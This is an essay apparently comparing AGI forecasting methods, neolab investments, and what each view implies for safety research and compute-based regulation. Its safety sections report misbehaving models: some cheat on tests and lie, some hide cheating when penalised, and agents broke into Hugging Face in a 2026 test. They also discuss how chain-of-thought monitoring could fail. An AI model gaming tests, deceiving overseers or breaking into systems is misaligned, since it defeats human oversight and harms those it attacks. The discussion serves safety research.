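The simplest starting point is a p of one half, which comes from an old rule for events that have never happened. That value would have given researchers in 1956 an absurdly high 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson chose a much lower value by looking at how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken. (Epoch AI says he settled on 4%, but its results fit a value of about 1/300.) With p at 1/300, the yearly chance of success falls only from 0.33% in the first year to 1/370, or 0.27%, after 70 years of failure. The chance of success within the next ten years is then 2.6%.

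Davidson also tried other ways of counting attempts. When he counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of training compute as an attempt, there were many more attempts per year, and his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. His overall estimate was 8%. As he acknowledges, the method doesn't account for how close existing systems are to AGI. It is therefore a reasonable starting point for a forecast made in 1956, or perhaps 2010, but it leaves out nearly everything researchers have learned since.

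The Median Group, a research group, tried to use more of the record by counting insights, meaning advances in understanding that let a machine do more with the same resources. Suppose researchers have had 200 insights and now have five a year, and that the chance of AGI needing more than N in total is 200/N. Then AGI has an even chance of needing more than 400, and the next 200 would take 40 years. Splitting every insight in two wouldn't change the answer, because both the total and the yearly rate would double. The method's weakness is that it counts every insight equally, although the transformer did far more for progress than most of the others.

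Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gets much shorter waits by looking only at the latest big idea. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If a is the number of years since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next one is:

a / (a + t)

This formula is right if today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five. He concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should take seriously the possibility of AGI in the next few years.

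Davidson's calculation follows the same formula with a equal to 369, and the Median Group example does with a equal to 40. The methods look very different, but in these examples they disagree only about one number. For Alexander's version, that number depends on the event that starts the clock:

| Starting event | Median wait | 25% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 71% |
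| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 36% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 24% |
| Backpropagation becomes widely known, 1986 | 40 years | 13 years | 11% |
| AI research begins, 1956 | 70 years | 23 years | 7% |

People choose these events in hindsight because they turned out to matter, so we can't use the formula to tell which row is right. The next breakthrough of a given size also may not be the one that AGI requires. Alexander suggests that Lindy's law gives an upper bound, since there are more researchers than ever and AI will soon help them. That goes too far, because his own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010.

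His estimate also changes a lot if AGI needs two discoveries and researchers can't start looking for the second until they have made the first. If the wait for each discovery follows the formula with a equal to nine, the median total is about 28 years, and the chance of finishing within three years falls from 25% to about 4%. If researchers can look for both at once, the median is about 22 years.

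Alexander's last argument is that companies have no reason to try new paradigms while scaling still works. When scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they test ideas they already have, and then progress resumes. This requires that the right idea already exists and that somebody recognises it. He is more convincing when he argues that a new discovery could be put to use faster than the transformer was. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer mostly because companies had to build up to the necessary scale, and a new method could use the computers they now have.

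### Byrnes and a sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for clues about AGI, thinks AGI could arrive suddenly because it depends on a missing idea. In his 2025 *Foom & Doom* essays, he argues that people can learn language, invent science and run companies because the brain has a powerful general learning method that language models lack. He thinks the core of that method is fairly simple, and that once somebody finds it, a line of research that had seemed irrelevant could lead to superhuman AI with little further work and little computing power.

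The arithmetic makes the claim about computing power plausible. Moravec's last estimate for the brain was 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Thirty years of learning at that speed takes about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A thousand leading AI chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could do that many in 28 hours if they ran at full speed throughout. If Byrnes is right, trends in compute and time horizons would give no warning, because they would not include the system that mattered.

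The natural reply is that new methods work badly at first. Researchers had used attention in translation for three years before the transformer, and the transformer's advantage over older networks grew as developers scaled it up. A half-right method would probably produce interesting results, attract money and imitators, and need a lot of compute until people learned to use it efficiently. Byrnes could answer that the brain's method may do nothing impressive until it is nearly complete.

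The reply is stronger on this point, since animals with much simpler brains than ours can learn useful things, so an early version of the right method should learn something too. But people might not notice it among thousands of other papers, and given Alexander's point about existing computers, the step from a promising result to AGI could be short. It seems more plausible that AGI would arrive within a year or two of the first good results than with no warning.

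### A mixture of the views

Most people aren't certain which view is right, so a sensible forecast combines them. The figures below are invented for illustration and give the chance of AGI within five years under four assumptions about what is missing. The cases with missing inventions use Alexander's formula with a nine-year-old paradigm and allow one year to turn the last discovery into AGI. The final case uses Davidson's formula with p = 1/300.

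| What AGI needs | Probability that this is true | Chance of AGI within five years if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods | 40% | 60% | 24.0% |
| One invention | 30% | 31% | 9.2% |
| Two inventions in sequence | 20% | 6% | 1.2% |
| A theory of intelligence | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The total is about 35%. Over ten years it would be about 53%, if the chance with known methods rose to 85%. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter over five years:

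| Input | Range tried | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that known methods are enough | 0% to 100% | 18% to 60% |
| Chance of AGI within five years if they are | 30% to 90% | 23% to 47% |
| Age of the current paradigm | 40 years to 2 years | 27% to 51% |
| Time from the last discovery to AGI | 3 years to none | 30% to 36% |
| First-year probability in Davidson's formula | 1/1,000 to 1/2 | 34% to 35% |

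The probability that known methods are enough affects the result most. Its range is realistic, because some people in this dispute hold views near each end. Refining Davidson's prior hardly changes a five-year forecast, but it would matter a lot to someone who was nearly sure that a theory had to come first.

The four cases aren't independent, because AI might help to find the missing invention. If AI made the search for inventions five times faster after two years, the chance in the one-invention case would rise from 31% to 57%, and the total from 35% to 46%. The more AI can speed up research, the less the forecast depends on whether an invention is missing. This brings the forecast dates closer together but doesn't settle what AGI requires.

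### Surveys and expert panels

Surveys give much later dates than the AI Futures Project does, partly because the questions differ. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The same respondents gave 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median for AGI from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the site's standard for AGI is easier to meet than many definitions.

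In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which required it to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, and skilled general forecasters gave 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave that an 80% chance, so its overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The mixture above gives such a low figure only if one strongly doubts known methods, expects a long wait for inventions, or sets a higher bar for AGI.

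In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three types and trace their differences to three disagreements: whether current approaches have limits that scaling can't overcome, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve once it helps with its own development. Someone who expects scaling to work can therefore still give a late date if the question is about jobs rather than what a system can do in a laboratory. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to get the full benefit of electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so past delays may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

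The report also lists events that should make people with long timelines reconsider, including AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's week-long tasks are too short to count as the first. Whether the second has happened depends on what "substantially" means. By August, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research but did large parts of nearly all of it.

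Experts also disagree about nearer events. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. If OpenAI's claim of September 2026 turns out to be a full solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven, AI will have done it 14 years before 2040.

Long-range forecasts are harder to check and may reflect habit as much as evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of limited data on past predictions, which found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast. The researchers who said 2047 in 2023 and the experts who said 2050 in 2026 both put it 24 years away.

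## What each view implies for research priorities

People's views about what AGI needs also affect where they want money and researchers to go. Someone who expects scaling to be enough will order chips and electricity early, since data centres take years to build. Supporters of the design claim would hire engineers to build memory, tools and checks around existing models. If an invention is missing, it makes more sense to fund many groups to try different approaches, and to keep a large computer free for whatever looks promising. A funder who thinks a theory must come first would support a few researchers willing to work on it for years, but would have no good way to tell after five years whether the researchers were getting closer.

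### The money behind the alternatives

The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres. Spending on alternatives is harder to estimate. Researchers who leave these companies often start "neolabs", which put long-term research ahead of products. The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had raised $23 billion over two years, Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. The investment firm Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion raised since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis includes companies that work on robotics or apply AI to science.

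Neither total measures what investors spend on replacing language models. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, raised $2 billion and offers a service for customising existing models. But even if data centres cost only $200 billion a year, two years of spending on them would be 17 times The Economist's total.

The founders of four neolabs are prominent in the argument about AGI. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is betting on world models, which predict a summary of what will happen instead of every pixel. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* puts AMI Labs' first funding round at $1.03 billion. The company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says it starts with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months. It had about a dozen researchers in March 2026, according to IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026).

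The best-known result for LeCun's approach, the V-JEPA 2 robot, came from Meta before he left. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in late May included a proof supporting the approach but also showed that current models are brittle.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from experience instead of human text. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* says he plans to train agents in simulated environments, where they would develop new abilities by trial and error. The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The company doesn't seem to have published any results yet, but AlphaZero, which Silver helped create, mastered chess and Go this way.

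Go has exact rules and a clear winner, but Silver hopes his systems will discover new science and even new forms of government. An agent in a simulator can work out surprising consequences of the laws its designers programmed, but it can't discover that those laws are wrong. That would require real-world experiments, which are slow and expensive.

Ndea, the company of François Chollet and Mike Knoop, is pursuing program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that reproduces some examples. Suppose the right program has six steps, with 50 possible instructions for each. A blind search would have to consider 50<sup>6</sup>, or about 16 billion, programs. If a neural network picks the five most promising instructions for each step, only 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, are left. But if those five include the right instruction only 90% of the time at each step, the search misses the program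 almost half the time. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* describes this combination of search and deep learning as an unconventional path.

Ndea's approach has become less unconventional, because language models now solve Chollet's own puzzles by writing programs, running them and revising them. Ndea would need to show that it can do this with much less training or on problems where language models fail, and it doesn't seem to have published a result. Y Combinator, the startup programme that backs it, lists a team of 15. A company directory entry, *Ndea*, gives its funding as $43 million, but that figure is weakly supported.

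Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised far more than the other three and disclosed the least. In August 2026, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* reported that SSI had published no research in two years. Sutskever has said only that he has promising ideas and wants to investigate them. Also in August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* collected rumours that SSI had built a model whose parameters keep changing as it reads. This would be a breakthrough in continual learning, but the evidence was anonymous posts and speculation by outside experts.

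| Company | Technical bet | Reported funding | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | Preprints from LeCun's circle; V-JEPA 2 came earlier, from Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience in simulations | $1.1 billion | None apparent; AlphaZero came earlier, from DeepMind |
| Ndea | Program synthesis with neural networks | $43 million | None apparent |
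| SSI | Undisclosed | $8 billion | None in its first two years |

Together the four have raised about $10 billion, and SSI raised almost four-fifths of it. So investors have mostly bet on Sutskever rather than on any method that outsiders can assess.

### Why spending is weak evidence of belief

People who want new ideas also want large computers, so these sums don't divide neatly into support for scale through data centres and support for invention through neolabs. Nvidia (2026) announced in July that its next generation of chips would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. It also invested in SSI, and eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investment was $5 billion. Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) reports that Ineffable is getting the same kind of chips through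 Google Cloud.

Companies that believe in scaling also use much of their hardware for experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models. The companies also use their data centres to answer customers' questions, a service that would be worth paying for even if AGI never arrived.

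Competition can make a company spend heavily on something it expects to fail. Suppose its directors think that scaling has a 20% chance of producing AGI, and that building it first would be worth $3 trillion. Spending $300 billion on scaling then has an expected return of $600 billion. They may also fear that a rival will build it if they don't.

The same logic applies to investors in neolabs. Ineffable's investors valued the company at $5.1 billion. If success would make it worth $1 trillion, they break even on average if the chance of success is about 0.5%, or somewhat more once later investors dilute their stake. They can therefore invest even if they are almost certain that Silver is wrong.

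Some investors back both sides, and those that sell chips or computing power to labs on both sides don't need to predict which method will win. Google owns DeepMind, has invested in Ineffable and sells it computing power. Nvidia has invested in AMI, Ineffable and SSI, and Globes expects SSI to return the money by buying Nvidia's chips.

Neolab valuations also depend heavily on who the founders are. Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before anyone knows whether their idea works. But investors can revalue a biotechnology company after each clinical trial its drug has to pass, while a neolab can raise money at a higher valuation without passing any such test. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes Ben Spector, a 25-year-old on leave from his doctorate, whose company Flapping Airplanes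 raised $180 million without an idea for a product. LeBrun himself predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

### How to divide research effort

Large companies can pursue both approaches. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis told the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and that he would bet on AGI needing both. This fits his view that one or two breakthroughs may be missing. But "effort" could mean staff, money or computing time. If half the researchers work on new ideas with small models, they may use only a tenth of the computing time. "Innovation" could also include better ways to train language models, which LeCun wouldn't count as an alternative.

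A partner at HV Capital says commercial pressure limits research at large companies, especially research outside language models, according to a CNBC report relayed by in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026). HV Capital helped to lead AMI's funding round, so it benefits if people believe this. Google DeepMind is a partial counterexample, since Transformer reports that at the start of 2025 the company announced large models that simulate the world. But senior people are leaving large companies. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver recruited six of them in September alone.

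Even a company that is confident in scaling can afford to fund other approaches. Under the scaling law that DeepMind measured in 2022, training a model with 1% less compute increases the reducible part of its error by less than 0.2%. For a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, 1% is $1 billion, which is about what AMI raised in its first round. The company would hardly notice the difference in its models, and the possible gain is large if scaling turns out not to be enough.

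The main objection to this calculation is that good researchers may be scarcer than money, so a company that moves its best people to a long shot may lose more than 0.2%. That is a good reason to move only a few of them, but it doesn't justify having everyone work on the same thing.

### Safety research under each view

Safety researchers face a harder version of this choice, because their work is useful only if it applies to the systems that turn out to matter. If AGI will be a bigger language model in a better harness, they can study its failures now. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, relies heavily on evidence from current models. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more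 cleverly.

Some current methods for monitoring AI systems would not work under a different paradigm. Developers often check on a reasoning model by reading the steps it writes out, which are mostly in ordinary language because the model learned from human text. If an agent learned only from simulations, nothing in its training would lead it to reason in English. LeCun's world models make predictions as lists of numbers, so developers would have no written steps to read.

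Continual learning would cause a different problem, because companies now test a model before release and assume that customers will get the same model. If SSI's system did keep changing its parameters, the results would apply only to the version tested. If a million users each had a copy that learned from them, there would be a million models to check. AI consultant Uri Eliabayev warned in an interview with Globes that constant learning could change such a system's nature in unexpected ways.

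This favours theory that would apply to any learning system. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely. In one project, its researchers analyse a network's parameters to estimate how often the network will do something very rare. If a model does something disastrous once in ten billion attempts, a million test runs have only a 0.01% chance of revealing it. A successful analysis could find the danger before it happens. So far researchers have managed this only for small models, and nobody knows whether it will work for large ones.

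It also favours work on brain-like learning. Steven Byrnes expects AGI to learn roughly as the brain does, so he studies the older parts of the brain that supply its rewards, such as pleasure, pain and the wish for other people's approval. He wants to know which of these rewards make most people care about others, because designers of brain-like AGI would have to choose its rewards. If AGI turns out to be a language model, much of this work may be irrelevant.

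The reply is that safety findings and methods have already carried over between quite different systems. In 2016, OpenAI trained a small network to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The network learned to circle, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Language models now do something similar when they alter a test so that their faulty code will pass. The two systems have little in common except that developers trained both to get a high score. Silver's agents would also be trained that way, so Christiano's warning may apply even more strongly to those agents than to language models.

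Methods for looking inside networks have also transferred. Researchers first traced how particular groups of artificial neurons detect curves or dogs' heads in networks that recognise images, then adapted the approach to transformers. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so some of the same tools should work on it. Skills such as designing tests that a model can't easily cheat on, investigating incidents and auditing companies will still apply when the network changes.

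Methods and institutions transfer to AI systems that learn in a different way, but specific guarantees may not. For example, a company that has shown that its language model doesn't deceive people has shown very little about such a system.

Timing is another reason to study current models first. In the invented figures from the combined forecast earlier, known methods account for roughly 70% of the chance of AGI within five years, even though they have only a 40% chance of being enough. Work on a later paradigm can wait until people know what it is. Byrnes would object that a missing idea could lead to AGI too suddenly to leave time for that work, so some people should prepare for that possibility now, even if most don't.

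### Rules based on training compute

Many AI laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute is a convenient threshold because developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin, and regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure abilities.

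These rules assume that dangerous abilities require a lot of compute. If AGI comes from scaling, that assumption is reasonable for the first company to build it, but quickly becomes less so for those that follow. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in a little over two years. A model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would by then need only 10<sup>24</sup>, and regulators would no longer presume it to be risky, even though its abilities would be the same. They could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover a growing number of harmless models.

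A new paradigm could make the assumption false from the start. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a brain, thirty years of learning might take about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is 1% of the European threshold and 0.1% of the Californian one. California also imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. SSI had no revenue in 2025, so it could have trained a very large model without taking on those duties.

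OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes measuring the model instead, with capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. A company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. Perplexity is another way to express the average penalty a model gets for predicting text, so a lower number means better predictions. If the average penalty is 2.13, perplexity is e<sup>2.13</sup>, or about 8.4, which means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 8.4 equally likely tokens.

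Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it also reflects gains from more efficient training. But a model could become much better at breaking into computers while its perplexity hardly changed. Perplexity also fits badly with OpenAI's own requirement that standards accommodate different technical approaches, since an agent that never learned to predict text has no meaningful perplexity. Such an agent would have to be assessed mostly by the "other evaluations".

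Compute thresholds still make sense as a first filter. SSI and Ineffable are both buying large amounts of computing power, which suggests that even a new paradigm may need a lot of it at first. But it would be a mistake to treat a company below the threshold as safe without looking at what its systems can do.

### Work that is useful either way

Security is the clearest example of work that is useful however AGI arrives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, though the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and didn't treat people as obstacles. Stronger barriers around a test computer, limited access to passwords, and a log that agents can't alter would help whether the system is a language model or an agent trained in simulations.

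Tests for abilities that current systems lack are useful for a similar reason. With a months-long test of continual learning, for example, regulators would find out if a small company solved the problem. The test should be open to any system that can do the tasks, including one that doesn't use language. These tests would be most valuable if outside evaluators ran them before a company used a new model internally, since the company can use the model for its own research long before selling it.

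Researchers could also measure how well safety results transfer between different kinds of AI. For example, they could take the finding that penalties sometimes teach a language model to hide its cheating, and repeat the experiment on a world model and on an agent trained without human text. If the finding held in all three, researchers would have more reason to expect it in future kinds of AI. The experiments could start with small systems, so they wouldn't require a data centre.

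Christiano also wants governments and companies to be able to slow development when they need to. That requires shared standards, ways to check that rivals are complying, and people with the authority to stop a training run. OpenAI says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. These measures may have to be set up quickly if AGI comes from scaling, or before the idea appears if it comes from an unexpected one.
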